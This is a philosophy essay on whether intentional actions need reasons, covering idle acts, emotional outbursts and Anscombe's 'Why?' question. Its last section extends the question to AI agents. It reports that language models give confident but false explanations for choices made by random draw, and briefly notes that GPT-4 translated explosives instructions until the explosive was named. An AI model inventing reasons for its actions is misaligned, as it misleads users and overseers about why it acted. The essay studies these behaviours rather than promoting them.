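Scarantino and Nielsen argue that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. To show that such pairs are not sufficient, they imagine a second widower, John, who feels no grief but has a fetish for his dead wife's clothes. He has the same desire as the grieving man to roll around in them, and the same belief about how to do it. The pair therefore can't be what makes the grieving man's action emotional.

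They also borrow an example from Craig DeLancey, in which an enraged man shoots a dog that has attacked his daughter and keeps shooting long after it is dead. If he had shot the dog because he wanted to kill it and believed shooting would do that, he would have stopped once it died. They say that even in more ordinary cases, frightened people don't act as if they were simply pursuing safety. A man who fears snow will bring down his roof may forget his children's coats, trip over things and shout confused instructions.

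These examples do less to settle whether outbursts have reasons. Smith claimed only that the desire and the belief make something an action, not that they explain why it is emotional, and John's case doesn't challenge that claim. The frightened man is clumsy, but he has an excellent reason to leave the house and leaves for that reason. The man with the gun is the most promising case, but Smith could say that he wanted to go on shooting and not just to kill the dog. Scarantino and Nielsen object that philosophers who stretch beliefs and desires to fit whatever emotional people do end up with a trivial or untestable claim, which seems fair here.

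They also think that Hursthouse explains too little, because she doesn't say what emotions are. Sabine Döring (2003) had suggested that the feeling involved in an emotion moves people to act. But many feelings don't move anyone, such as the feeling of air from a ceiling fan blowing through one's hair. Scarantino and Nielsen propose that an emotion is usually a tendency to pursue a certain goal, and that this tendency takes priority over whatever else the person is doing. Fear aims at avoiding something dangerous, for example, and anger at removing an obstacle that seems blameworthy. The person's rational control affects whether and how she acts on the tendency. Hursthouse's examples then turn out to be of different kinds:

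- Some serve the emotion's own goal. Love seeks closeness, and rumpling someone's hair is a way of being close. Shame seeks to hide, so urgently that the person covers her face even when the dark already hides it.
- Some serve the goal only symbolically. The widower can no longer be close to his wife, so he turns to her clothes, and Jane attacks the photograph instead of Joan.
- Some have no connection with the goal. A man gets an upsetting call from his boss, who is out of reach, and kicks the door. Scarantino and Nielsen compare him to a male stickleback, a small fish that starts ventilating his nest when a female's lack of response keeps him from mating.

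Scarantino and Nielsen conclude that "arational" is a misleading word because it suggests that people do these things for "no reason". But many of the reasons they found are explanatory reasons. The man kicks the door because his boss is out of reach, though he doesn't regard this as a point in favour of kicking it. If he instead punches a hole in a wall to make an opponent back down, he may be acting for a reason of his own, and Hursthouse would not count his action as arational.

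### Doing justice to the occasion

A better way to find reasons for outbursts is to ask what the agents themselves might see in them. In *Expressive Actions*, Bennett (2016) uses the example of his grandfather's funeral, at which he and his brothers decided to carry the coffin themselves. They may have wanted to please their mother, follow tradition or show the other mourners something. But Bennett thinks they also had another kind of reason. Carrying the coffin was almost the last thing anyone could do for their grandfather, and it was a fitting way to honour him. It did justice to their loss and didn't have to achieve anything further. He argues that philosophers overlook reasons like this if they assume that every reason for an action is a reason to use some means to an end.

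Bennett interprets several of Hursthouse's examples in the same way. People ruffle the hair only of someone close to them who is smaller or more junior, so the gesture suits a parent's affection. People who jump for joy move upward, which we associate with power and open possibilities. The eyes in a rival's picture are not an arbitrary target either, because her beauty depends on them.

People who jump for joy, unlike the brothers, have no time to think about what would be fitting. Bennett answers that people often respond to reasons out of habit, without deliberating, and this is surely right. A larger difficulty is that his interpretations show why an action would suit someone who wanted to mark an occasion, but not that the person acted because it was suitable. We can sometimes find out by asking whether something else would have served just as well. If Jane would have left a stranger's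 photograph alone, it matters to her whom the picture shows, and Bennett's explanation is plausible. If the man at the door would just as readily have kicked a bin, he wasn't looking for a fitting object. Bennett doesn't claim to explain all emotional behaviour, and he thinks his account suits fear badly.

Raz would say that outbursts, like idle acts, are less than fully intentional, because the emotion weakens the agent's control. This is plausible for a man who breaks his toe on the door. But Bennett reports that Raz also recognised that strong emotion can bring great self-control. Jane would need a steady hand to scratch out the eyes without marking the rest of the face.

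### A verdict on each family

An agent who chooses between tied options still acts for a reason. The shopper took the left-hand tin because she needed tomatoes, and the woman with the free evening went to the concert for the music. Neither needs a further reason for rejecting the alternative.

Some idle acts are not intentional, and others are intentional but done for no reason. A man who doesn't notice his tongue moving is not moving it intentionally. A woman who is idly drumming does so intentionally, because she knows what she is doing and can stop. She has a reason if she drums for relief or pleasure, but she can also drum without seeking either.

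Only some outbursts are done for a reason. Jane has a reason if she attacks the picture because it is of Joan and attacking it suits her hatred. So does a parent who ruffles a child's hair to be close to her. The man who kicks whatever is nearest has no reason, unless he is trying to frighten someone or calm himself down. He still acts intentionally if he aims the kick and could have held it back. If his leg shoots out before he can stop it, the kick is closer to the soldier's click of the heels.

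## The dispute over the question itself, 2009 to the present

At least some people who drum their fingers or kick doors for no reason are acting intentionally, so Anscombe has to explain how the question "Why?" can apply to their actions. She said that "no reason" answers the question, just as "None" answers a question about how much money is in someone's pocket. Pamela Hieronymi took up the comparison in 2009 and proposed a counterpart to the pocket. In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien argues that the comparison fails and that the reason-seeking question does not apply to every intentional action.

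According to her, both followers of Anscombe and philosophers who disagree with Anscombe about much else claim that the question applies to every intentional action. A single counterexample would refute this claim.

### Corrective answers and unsound questions

In O'Brien's example, someone asks, "Why did you steal the tarts?" "Because they looked so good" and "Because I wanted to stop the Queen of Hearts eating them" are direct answers, since each picks one of the possibilities that the question offers. "I didn't steal the tarts!" is a corrective answer. It may be true and helpful, but it rejects something the questioner took for granted. A sound question has at least one true direct answer. If the corrective answer is true, this question has no true direct answer and is therefore unsound.

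These terms come from the logic of questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel proposed in 1976 that a question presupposes a statement if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. Someone who denies a presupposition gives a corrective answer, which most theorists don't count as a direct answer.

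O'Brien applies this to a person who is raising her hand and, when asked why, truthfully says "No reason". Direct answers would include "I want to stretch my muscles" and "I'm trying to catch my friend's attention". O'Brien thinks people want such answers in order to learn what recommended the action to the agent. By saying "No reason", the person tells the questioner that he was wrong to expect that anything did. O'Brien adds that the person is raising her hand very idly, without particularly wanting to. O'Brien needs this detail because she counts desires as reasons, so "I just wanted to" might otherwise be a true direct answer.

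Her argument then goes as follows:

1. The reason-seeking question applies to an action only if the question is sound.
2. Its direct answers are those that give the agent's reasons.
3. When someone acts intentionally for no reason, no such answer is true.
4. So the question is unsound, and does not apply to what she is doing.
5. So the question does not apply to every intentional action.

This result does not apply to the question about the pocket, because that question asks for a quantity, and zero is a quantity. The questioner may expect there to be some money but does not presuppose it. O'Brien therefore classes "None" as a direct answer and "No reason" as a corrective one.

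An Anscombean might reject step 1. O'Brien defends it by saying that a claim about intentional action and our enquiries into it should be about well-formulated enquiries, and that soundness is a large part of being well formulated. But people often ask sensible questions that turn out to be unsound. A detective can sensibly ask who poisoned the colonel, even if the post-mortem later shows that he died of a heart attack.

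Anscombe can't simply say, however, that a question applies whenever it is sensible to ask it. In her example, a man saws a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. A neighbour could sensibly ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank, but the question would not apply. So Anscombe needs to explain why the question doesn't apply when the questioner wrongly assumes that the man knew whose plank it was, but does apply when the questioner wrongly assumes that he had a reason.

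She defines the relevant sense of "Why?" as the one in which "the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting". The phrase "if positive" suggests that a negative answer to the question is equally legitimate. If "no reason" is such an answer, step 2 is false.

### Is "no reason" like "none"?

Whether a reply is direct depends on what the question requests. Wisniewski, in *Semantics of Questions*, considers "Who likes Mary?" as a request to indicate everyone who likes her. "John likes Mary" is then a possible but insufficient answer, whereas "Only John likes Mary" is direct, because it gives exactly the information requested. A complete list can also be empty, so if nobody likes Mary, "Nobody" is as complete a reply as "Only John" would be if he alone liked her.

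Two theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy differ on whether "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" has a true answer when nobody is coming. Charles Hamblin, on whom O'Brien relies, held that a question sets up a choice among propositions, which here include "Paul is coming". If nobody is coming, none of these propositions is true, so the question is unsound by O'Brien's definition. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof count only exhaustive answers, such as "Only Paul and Nina are coming". The question has a true exhaustive answer in every possible situation, including the one in which nobody comes.

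If we model the question about the raised hand on Hamblin's theory, it presents a choice of reasons that doesn't include "no reason". If we model it on Groenendijk and Stokhof's, it is a request for the full list of the agent's reasons, and "no reason" means that the list is empty. Both theories were built for questions like "who" and "which", so neither settles how to treat "why". But they show that O'Brien can't get step 2 from logic alone. According to the encyclopedia, "answer" is a technical term whose meaning differs from theory to theory.

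Ordinary usage might settle the matter. Eilam and Lai argue in *Sorting Out the Implications of Questions* that "Who bought the book?" suggests that someone did but does not presuppose it, which is why "No one" is a proper answer. A speaker of the House can ask who is in favour of amending the Bill of Rights without believing that anyone is. By contrast, "Never" is a bad answer to "When did John buy that book?", because that question presupposes that he bought it.

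Eilam and Lai group "why" with "when". Part of their evidence comes from Korean and Japanese. In Korean, putting a word for "no one" before "who" makes the question unacceptable, while putting it before "when" has little effect. A Japanese question meaning "Why did no one come?" is also acceptable. They propose that speakers treat presupposed material as background, where a word like "no one" can appear without disrupting the question.

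This evidence seems to support O'Brien by giving "Why?" a genuine presupposition, but it does not show that the question presupposes a reason as well as an action. "When did John buy that book?" presupposes that he bought it, and "Why did no one come?" presupposes that no one came. Likewise, "Why are you raising your hand?" presupposes that you are raising your hand. The reply that matches "Never" is "I'm not raising it", whereas someone who answers "No reason" concedes that the hand is going up. "When" questions have no equivalent of "No reason", because if John bought the book, he bought it at some time.

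| Question | Reply | What the questioner takes for granted | Does the reply reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much money is in your pocket? | None | You have a pocket | No |
| Who came? | Nobody | There was something to come to | No |
| When did John buy that book? | Never | John bought it | Yes |
| Why are you raising your hand? | No reason | You are raising it on purpose and, according to O'Brien, for a reason | Only if O'Brien is right |

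A different test supports O'Brien's view. If two hosts both know that nobody came to their party, they agree about who came. Someone who has just checked an empty pocket knows how much money is in it. But if two passengers both know that the drummer has no reason, it is strange to say that they know *why* she is drumming, and more natural to say that they know there is no reason. This suggests that "no reason" is not one of the direct answers to the question "Why is she drumming?"

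The reply "No reason" might belong to a category in between. If someone asks "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", the reply that Ann isn't coming dispels the issue without resolving it as the questioner intended. Similarly, "No reason" may leave the passenger opposite the drummer with nothing left to ask, even though he didn't get the reason he asked for.

People can also ask "Why?" without assuming that there is a reason. A researcher might offer shoppers a tray of identical pens and ask each of them why she took that one. He expects most of them to say "no reason", so his form has a column for that answer. He could instead have asked "What reason, if any, did you have?", and "None" would have answered that question as directly as it answers "How much money do you have in your pocket?"

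Anscombe could therefore concede O'Brien's point about the English word "why" and restate her claim with "if any". But the new question is sound far too often, since "What reason, if any, did you have for sneezing?" also has a true direct answer, "None". If the claim is to tell us anything about intentional action, the question must presuppose something that the drummer has and the sneezer lacks. In Anscombe's comparison, the question about money presupposes a pocket, and she needs to say what corresponds to the pocket in action.

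### Practical knowledge as the pocket

One candidate is practical knowledge, the knowledge agents have of what they are intentionally doing. O'Brien considers the proposal that the reason-seeking question applies to an intentional action whenever asking it draws out this knowledge. The woman raising her hand knows that this is all she is doing and that she isn't doing it to do something else, and her "No reason" expresses that knowledge. Someone who says "I didn't realise I was doing that!" need not express any practical knowledge. The proposal therefore sorts the cases as Anscombe does, even if the question about the raised hand is unsound.

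O'Brien agrees that this may be a good way to mark off intentional actions, but she objects that the question no longer contributes anything and now looks like "a theoretical third wheel". If it applies even when it is unsound, it is a request for something the action doesn't have, and it is hard to see how we could learn what actions are from a question that misrepresents them. The cases have practical knowledge in common, and we could have said so without mentioning the question.

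A defender could reply that the question was never about reasons, and that people who ask "Why?" just want the agent's practical knowledge. "No reason" would then be a direct answer and the question would be sound. O'Brien thinks this gives up what made the original claim attractive, which was the prospect of explaining intentional action through a familiar social practice that we can study without a theory of the mind. To suit the theory, philosophers have put together a category of questions that ask for practical knowledge, whether or not the answers tell us what the agent saw in her action.

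Anscombe could reply that practical knowledge is not so easy to identify without the question. Her sleeper knows without observation that his body jerked, and we need to say why his knowledge isn't practical when the drummer's is. O'Brien describes practical knowledge as suitably related to the reasoning on which an agent acts, but the drummer didn't reason her way to drumming. O'Brien acknowledges that such an agent's knowledge may outstrip her practical reasoning, so we need another account of what makes it practical. Anscombe can say that drumming belongs with the things people give reasons for and jerking in one's sleep does not. The question would then help identify practical knowledge, but this would not show that the question is indispensable, since O'Brien could appeal instead to the control that the drummer has, because she can stop, and the sleeper lacks.

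### Pockets, games and paradigm cases

In his 2020 guide to *Intention*, John Schwenkler adds a competitive game to Anscombe's example of a pocket. We can sensibly ask who won the game, just as we can ask what is in the pocket or what reason explains an intentional action. O'Brien uses the game to construct another defence of Anscombe's view. A game without a score may be defective as a game, and an action without a reason may likewise be defective as an action. The claim would then be that the reason-seeking question applies to every *paradigm* intentional action, and that these actions set the standard for the rest.

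O'Brien objects that we would now have to explain "paradigm" as well as "applies". She also lists features that intentional actions typically share and that have no clear connection with giving reasons. The agent knows in a special way that she is doing something of a certain kind. She uses her know-how, her action is suitably related to some motivational state, and she controls it so that it matches her plan. The woman who raises her hand for no reason seems to meet most or all of these conditions, so O'Brien asks why hers isn't a paradigm action.

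An Anscombean could answer that these features amount to intentional action only against a background of giving reasons, and O'Brien notes that Anscombe would say this. It seems better not to rely on this reply, because Schwenkler's comparisons don't need it. An empty pocket is a perfectly good pocket, and a drawn game of chess is a perfectly good game, although the true answer to "Who won?" is "Nobody". O'Brien arrives at the idea of a defect by moving from a game that nobody won to a game without a score.

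Whatever logicians decide about the status of "Nobody", it makes sense to ask "Who won?" about the drawn chess game because somebody could have won, whereas it makes no sense to ask it about two people strolling round a lake. On this reading, an intentional action can have a reason just as a contest can have a winner, even if a particular action turns out to have none. The comparison doesn't explain why intentional actions are the kind of thing that can have reasons.

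### Why people ask

O'Brien's own explanation is that people ask for an agent's reason because rational adults usually act only when something recommends the action to them. This explanation needs no special link between reasons and intentional action. Rational adults are selective because acting can take effort, have consequences and reveal things about them. A rational adult who raises her hand for no reason does something untypical of agents like her. O'Brien says the action is defective only as an action *for such an agent*, not in itself.

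People also ask for reasons for beliefs and failed attempts, but nobody concludes that a belief must be open to a reason-seeking question to be a belief. O'Brien thinks it simpler to suppose that all these questions are of one general type, which people use when an agent exercises, or seems to exercise, certain rational capacities.

This argument from simplicity does not refute the claim about intentional action, because that claim does not imply that the question applies to nothing else. An Anscombean can also object to relying on what people usually do. If someone doodles constantly and almost never has a reason for it, it is still proper to ask why she is drawing spirals. If she also fakes sneezes to get out of conversations, and does this more often than she really sneezes, it is still a mistake to ask for her reason when the sneeze is real. Whether the question is proper seems to depend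 on whether she is doing the thing on purpose, not on how often she has a reason for doing things of that kind.

O'Brien can explain this difference, because the doodler is exercising her rational capacities and the sneezer isn't. But then the question is proper partly because of something about the doodling itself, not only because of the kind of person doing it. That leaves only part of her diagnosis, that the question also requires a certain kind of agent. A dog can dig up a bone on purpose, but nobody can ask it why. This isn't a problem for Teichmann, who never treated the question as a test that each action must pass, and O'Brien allows that he may reject her way of stating the claim.

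### Settling whether to act

Hieronymi's counterpart to the pocket is the fact that the agent has settled whether to act, as Erin did when she left the room. In *The Will as Reason* (2009), Hieronymi uses this idea to argue against the view that practical reasoning ends in a judgement, such as "I ought to leave", which a separate capacity, the will, then puts into action. Supporters of this view point out that people act against their better judgement and choose between options when their reasons are equally balanced.

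If it is possible to act for no reason, that seems to be further evidence of a separate will. Raz held that one can choose only for what one takes to be a good reason. Harry Frankfurt found this implausible and wrote that choosing without a reason may not be sensible, but "it can be done". Hieronymi is inclined to agree with Frankfurt, but she doesn't think this implies a separate will. She understands practical reasoning as reasoning about *whether to act*, which ends in an intention. On this view, someone can settle that question when the reasons are balanced, against their judgement about what would be best, or for no reason.

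Settling a question in this sense is something a person does. A rainstorm can settle whether we go to the beach, but it doesn't raise or answer any question for itself. When a woman decides to accept a mission, she makes that decision for reasons, or at least might have. Others can therefore ask what her reasons were, and her decision may show her to be courageous or vindictive. Hieronymi calls this answerability. Nobody is answerable in this way for a muscle spasm or for seeing spots.

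The pocket comparison then works as Anscombe intended. Hieronymi says a question is apt if its assumptions are met. A question about the money in a man's pocket takes it for granted that he has a pocket, but not that there is anything in it. Someone who asks "Why are you drumming?" assumes that the drummer has settled for herself whether to drum, and wants to know whatever reasons she had. That assumption holds even if she had none. But a host who lays out the good china without recognising it has settled only whether to use these plates, not whether to use the good china. If she is asked why she is using the good china, her answer "I didn't know that I was" shows that the assumption was false.

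This account explains why the question doesn't apply to sneezes, which the phrase "if any" could not explain. It also suggests why people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, since the question they settled already contained a description of the action. And it gives Anscombe a principled way to reject step 2 of O'Brien's argument, because the questioner wants to find out about a reason and doesn't have to assume there is one.

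The drummer may not have settled anything, however, because she probably never considered whether to drum. Hieronymi replies that people also make judgements without deliberating. When an online poll asked whether the American footballer Michael Vick deserved to play again, for example, Hieronymi could answer immediately. But the poll put a question to her, whereas nobody raised the question of drumming before the passenger spoke. If the drummer had already settled that question merely by drumming on purpose, then "settled" may be another word for "intentional", and the account explains less than it seems to. The account is more informative about what happens after the passenger asks. If the drummer shrugs and carries on, she has clearly settled whether to drum, and she may still have no reason.

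Hieronymi also distinguishes answerability from other kinds of responsibility. A dog owner may be accountable when her dog misbehaves because she should have trained it, and a driver may be accountable when her worn brakes fail because she should have replaced them. But it makes no sense to ask the owner for her reasons for the dog's behaviour. The passenger could hold the drummer accountable for a suitcase rattling on the rack above him. He can complain about the noise of her drumming too, but he can also ask for her reason for it.

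### The 78 bus and the syllabus

O'Brien's *Answerability Without Reasons* (2021) cites Hieronymi as representative of the view that questions about intentional actions are requests for reasons. O'Brien objects that this view treats agents only as deliberators. People are also better or worse at carrying out their decisions, and others question and criticise them for that. She argues that agents answer first to *practical standards*, meaning what they must do to succeed in the action they intend.

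Someone making meringue has to whip egg whites, and someone making tea has to boil water. These standards differ from reasons, which count for or against an action and can be outweighed by other reasons. Once a tea-maker has decided to make tea, she has to switch on the kettle and scald the pot. She doesn't treat switching on the kettle as a point in favour of making tea, to be weighed against the trouble of scalding the pot.

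In one of O'Brien's examples, Sorin tells Sada at a bus stop that he is taking the 78 to town. The 78 and the 550 pull up together, and he starts to board the 550, which isn't going there. "Don't you need to get on the 78?" she asks. O'Brien thinks it more natural to interpret her as pointing out that he is carrying out an intention to take the 78, that this is the 78, and that he is about to get on a different bus, though we could also interpret her as asking about his reasons for going to town and for preferring the 78. Sada can point these things out without having any opinion about whether the trip is a good idea.

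In the other main example, Sally is typing late at night and a friend asks what she is doing. She says that she must make a syllabus before her first class in the morning. According to O'Brien, the friend wants to know which of several actions Sally is performing, since she might have been posting on social media or polishing a chapter of her book. Sally's answer identifies the action, and so tells her friend which standards she is trying to meet. Listing the advantages of having a syllabus would have been slightly off the point.

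O'Brien also denies that making a syllabus is Sally's reason for typing. A reason is a fact that favours an action, whereas making the syllabus, like the typing, is something going on. Sally never seems to think of it as a reason either. While she is deliberating, making a syllabus is one of her options. Once she has decided, she is committed to it, and when she starts typing, she thinks of the typing as making the syllabus.

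O'Brien continues the conversation to rebut the possible objection that the friend has only found out what Sally is doing and hasn't yet asked her to answer for it. "Isn't it too late to make a syllabus?" the friend asks. "Doesn't that take days?" Sally says it doesn't take that long and she can rework an old one. She has defended herself against a criticism without giving a reason for making a syllabus.

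Then the friend asks whether a good night's sleep isn't more important. Sally might say "I don't have a choice about this, I'm the instructor", which O'Brien interprets as a refusal to weigh the matter. She argues that someone committed to a role doesn't treat it as one consideration among others. But Sally might also say that it would be embarrassing to turn up without a syllabus and that writing one will help her prepare. O'Brien concedes that Sally is then giving reasons and that such answers are common. She concludes that reasons sometimes matter to answerability but that practical standards may be more fundamental.

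This disagreement is partly about the word "reason". In *Answerability Without Reasons*, a reason is a consideration that favours an action. In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien also counts intentions and overall ends as reasons. In that broader sense, "I'm making a syllabus" gives a reason for typing. Hieronymi takes a middle position, on which someone who says that she is washing the dishes because she is cleaning the kitchen may be giving her reason, or may only be indicating that her reasons for washing up are whatever reasons she has for cleaning the kitchen.

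The examples do show that we can question people about their actions, even people who have no reason for them, without asking what counts in favour of what they did. Suppose the drummer is idly tapping out a march and loses the beat. The percussionist across the aisle can ask "Shouldn't that be in four?", and if she is trying to play a march, she has made a mistake that she can correct. If she is letting her fingers fall as they like, she can get very little wrong, so he has almost nothing to ask about under practical standards.

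In both cases the standards concern how one drums, and she could meet all of them without there being any place for a reason. So they don't make it proper to ask her *why* she is drumming. To explain why the passenger's original question was proper, we still need something like Hieronymi's account, on which the drummer has settled whether to drum and so can give her reasons, if she had any.

O'Brien's argument is also compatible with a version of the reasons view. As she states it, the view is that agents are answerable because they are *capable* of recognising, weighing and acting on reasons. The drummer has that capacity even when she isn't using it to find a reason for drumming, since she would stop if a baby were asleep nearby. To show that practical standards are enough for answerability, O'Brien would need an agent who could follow them without being able to respond to reasons. Sorin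 would be such an agent if he could see that the 78 was the bus he had to board but couldn't see anything as counting for or against going to town. Sada could tell him he was getting on the wrong bus, but there would be little point in asking him why he was making the trip.

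## Asking artificial agents for their reasons

Some people would describe software as an agent that can follow practical standards but can't respond to reasons, and users already ask software why it did things. Suppose a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, has to save its analysis of a company's sales figures. Two file names, "sales-report" and "report-sales", would suit the user equally well, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A random draw produces "sales-report". When the user asks why the agent chose that name, it answers that putting the subject first makes the file easier to find.

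*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model makes such a choice. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for each possible next word or part of a word. A separate rule then selects the one with the highest score or draws one at random, and adds it to the text. Two runs that end with different file names are therefore in the same state until the draw. Nothing in the model beforehand explains why it wrote "sales-report" rather than "report-sales". The model answers the user later, from a state that already reflects the name.

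The answer could still be partly true, because the even odds rule out only a reason for preferring one name to the other. Perhaps the model would have given "sales-report" a probability of only 0.3 if putting the subject first did not make files easier to find. That consideration would then have raised the name's probability, while some other consideration did as much for "report-sales". The ease of finding files would be like the music that drew the woman to the concert.

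For a causal theorist like Davidson, whether the agent acted intentionally depends on whether it has states that function as a desire and a belief. If it does, and they caused it to save the results, its choice of name was intentional under the description "saving the results", just as the shopper's choice was under "taking a tin". If it has no such states, saving the file was not its action. The random draw doesn't affect either conclusion, and without those states the saving would not be an action even if the model had given one name a probability of 1. The user's question was a proper request for a cause, but the agent's reply is false if given as an explanation of why it chose that name over the other.

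Shkolnikov sets a stricter condition, defining agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. He compares this with Davidson's point that the reason for which someone acts must cause the action. The sales agent would probably fail Shkolnikov's test, because the user gave it its task. But Davidson asks whether a desire caused the action, wherever that desire came from. An office worker who saves a report because her manager told her to still saves it intentionally.

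Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance can predict that the agent will save the results under a sensible name, and that it will use another name if that one already exists. If such predictions work well, the saving counts as intentional under the stance. But nobody can use the stance to predict which of the two names will come up, since that depends on a random-number generator, so the stance gives no grounds for saying the agent prefers one. It is still proper to ask why the agent used that name, because taking the stance involves looking for reasons, but the true answer may be "no reason". Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, cite Rovane's objection that a rational being must see that it *ought* to be rational, and that successful predictions do not establish this.

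A practical-knowledge test is harder to apply. The agent can report that it named the file "sales-report", but the name is in the text it processes, which the user can also read. If the agent has no other source, it knows what it did as Speaks's patient knows from the mirror that her arm is moving. By this test, its choice would not be intentional, and it could refuse the question. To apply the test, we need to know whether a model has any access to what it was about to write apart from the text it wrote.

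### Defining intention for machines

Some computer scientists avoid relying on the agent's own account. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by how good the agent's alternatives would have been in other circumstances. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good for him, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

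The formal version compares policies, which are rules that tell an agent what to do in the light of what it can observe. Suppose the agent follows policy π but could have followed another policy, π̂. It intended a set of outcomes *Y* if, for some such alternative,

> expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when *Y* is fixed as it would be under π

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The second condition keeps out side effects such as the loss of Alice's car. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in particular settings, meaning particular values of the chance factors that the agent doesn't control.

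Ward and colleagues do not discuss a case like the file names, but we can apply their definition to it by giving the sales agent a utility of 1 if the results end up in a file with a sensible name and 0 if they don't. Not saving the results scores 0, but it would score 1 if they were going to appear in "sales-report" anyway. So if not saving is one of the alternatives, the agent intended the results to be in "sales-report". Using the other name already scores 1 without fixing any outcome. The smallest set of outcomes that makes it as good is therefore the empty set, and no outcome explains why the agent used one name rather than the other. We reached the same verdict about the shopper's tins.

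Now suppose that the agent adds a blank line to its log, and that its utility is the same with or without the line. Since doing nothing would have been just as good, the agent intended no outcome by adding it. In these terms, an idle act has the same utility as doing nothing, whereas picking is between equally good options that are both better than doing nothing. This account of picking fits Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's requirement that a picker prefer either option to neither.

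The agent may still have added the line intentionally. Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from acting intentionally. The drummer's case illustrates this difference.

An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) has an odder consequence for ties. As Ward and colleagues summarise it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the matter and the outcome is both possible under its policy and the best it could get. If the sales agent's policy is to draw at random, both names meet the last two conditions, so it would intend to use each of them, although it can use only one. Ward and colleagues avoid this by tying the intended outcome to the setting, so that the agent intends "sales-report" only when the draw selects that name.

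Since we can't easily inspect a model's beliefs or utilities, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test. An experimenter ensures that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent acts differently. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, advised calling for emergency help and warned against self-treatment. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

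Ties in utility make this test less reliable. The proof that it agrees with the original definition assumes that an agent changes its policy only for strictly higher utility, but the sales agent may write a different name the second time just because the random draw came out differently. Ward and colleagues model randomness as a private random seed that the agent can consult. The agent's policy is then the same in both runs, but an experimenter would need many runs to tell a changed policy from a different draw.

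Changing a prompt to hold one outcome fixed can also affect other things. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. They also suggest that it may have understood all along, and that the new wording may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

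### Willing a reason

Swanepoel and Corks think that how a system breaks ties is evidence about whether it is an agent. They rely on Ruth Chang's account of a person who has equal reason to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. She could toss a coin or go over her reasons again, but she could also *make* her secret love of sequins her reason for choosing the trapeze, by committing herself to it. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason. Swanepoel and Corks regard the ability to create such reasons as a hallmark of agency.

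Swanepoel and Corks ask how artificial systems break ties. Their main example is a group of neural networks that vote on which animal is in a photograph. If the vote splits evenly between "dog" and "cat", the designers can have the program favour the animal that was more common in its training data, add up how confident the networks were, or compare the photograph with the most similar ones it has seen. If that doesn't break the tie, the program can take the option with the lowest index number or draw at random. None of these methods involves turning a consideration into a reason by an act of will, so Swanepoel and Corks conclude that AI lacks this feature of agency.

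But a photograph is a poor example of a choice, because the animal in it is a dog or a cat however the networks vote. A tied vote shows that the evidence is inconclusive, and willing the animal to be a dog would not help. The sales agent, by contrast, has no fact about the file's real name to discover. Its choice is also too trivial for their test, since they follow Chang in allowing an agent simply to "plump" for an option when little is at stake. The random draw therefore counts against the sales agent no more than it counts against the shopper.

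Their argument is more relevant to serious choices, such as hiring one of two equally qualified candidates. They imagine a manager who makes one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason for choosing him. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman likewise argues that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. These are choices between options that are "on a par", meaning comparable but neither equal nor one better than the other.

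An observer cannot easily tell whether anyone has willed a reason. A language model that screens applicants may cite the debating club, as the manager does, but Swanepoel and Corks would say that it had willed nothing. The manager's word is not much better evidence, since she may have picked a candidate first and noticed the club afterwards.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Psychologists have found that people do give reasons in this way. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and people cited nonexistent differences between the pairs. Position was an explanatory reason for their choices, but the reasons they gave were not reasons for preferring that pair.

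Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one before asking for an explanation. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

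Wu repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers, and four times each they saw the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

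These experiments show that someone can sincerely give a reason that played no part in her choice, which is a problem for anyone who takes an agent's word as final. They don't show that the participants had no reasons for their original choices. Some people who missed a swap in Wu's study gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen.

### Testing a model's stated reason

An experiment by Shkolnikov closely resembles the case of the file names. He asked two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly among ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

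Shkolnikov also let a random draw make the choice and added the result to the text. The models' later answers then followed the draw about 99% of the time, and so did their explanations of why they had chosen that option. When the prompt supplied a reason as well as a choice, the models recovered that reason. So they can report a reason when there is one, but they also produce reasons for choices made at random. The sales agent would probably have defended "report-sales" just as readily.

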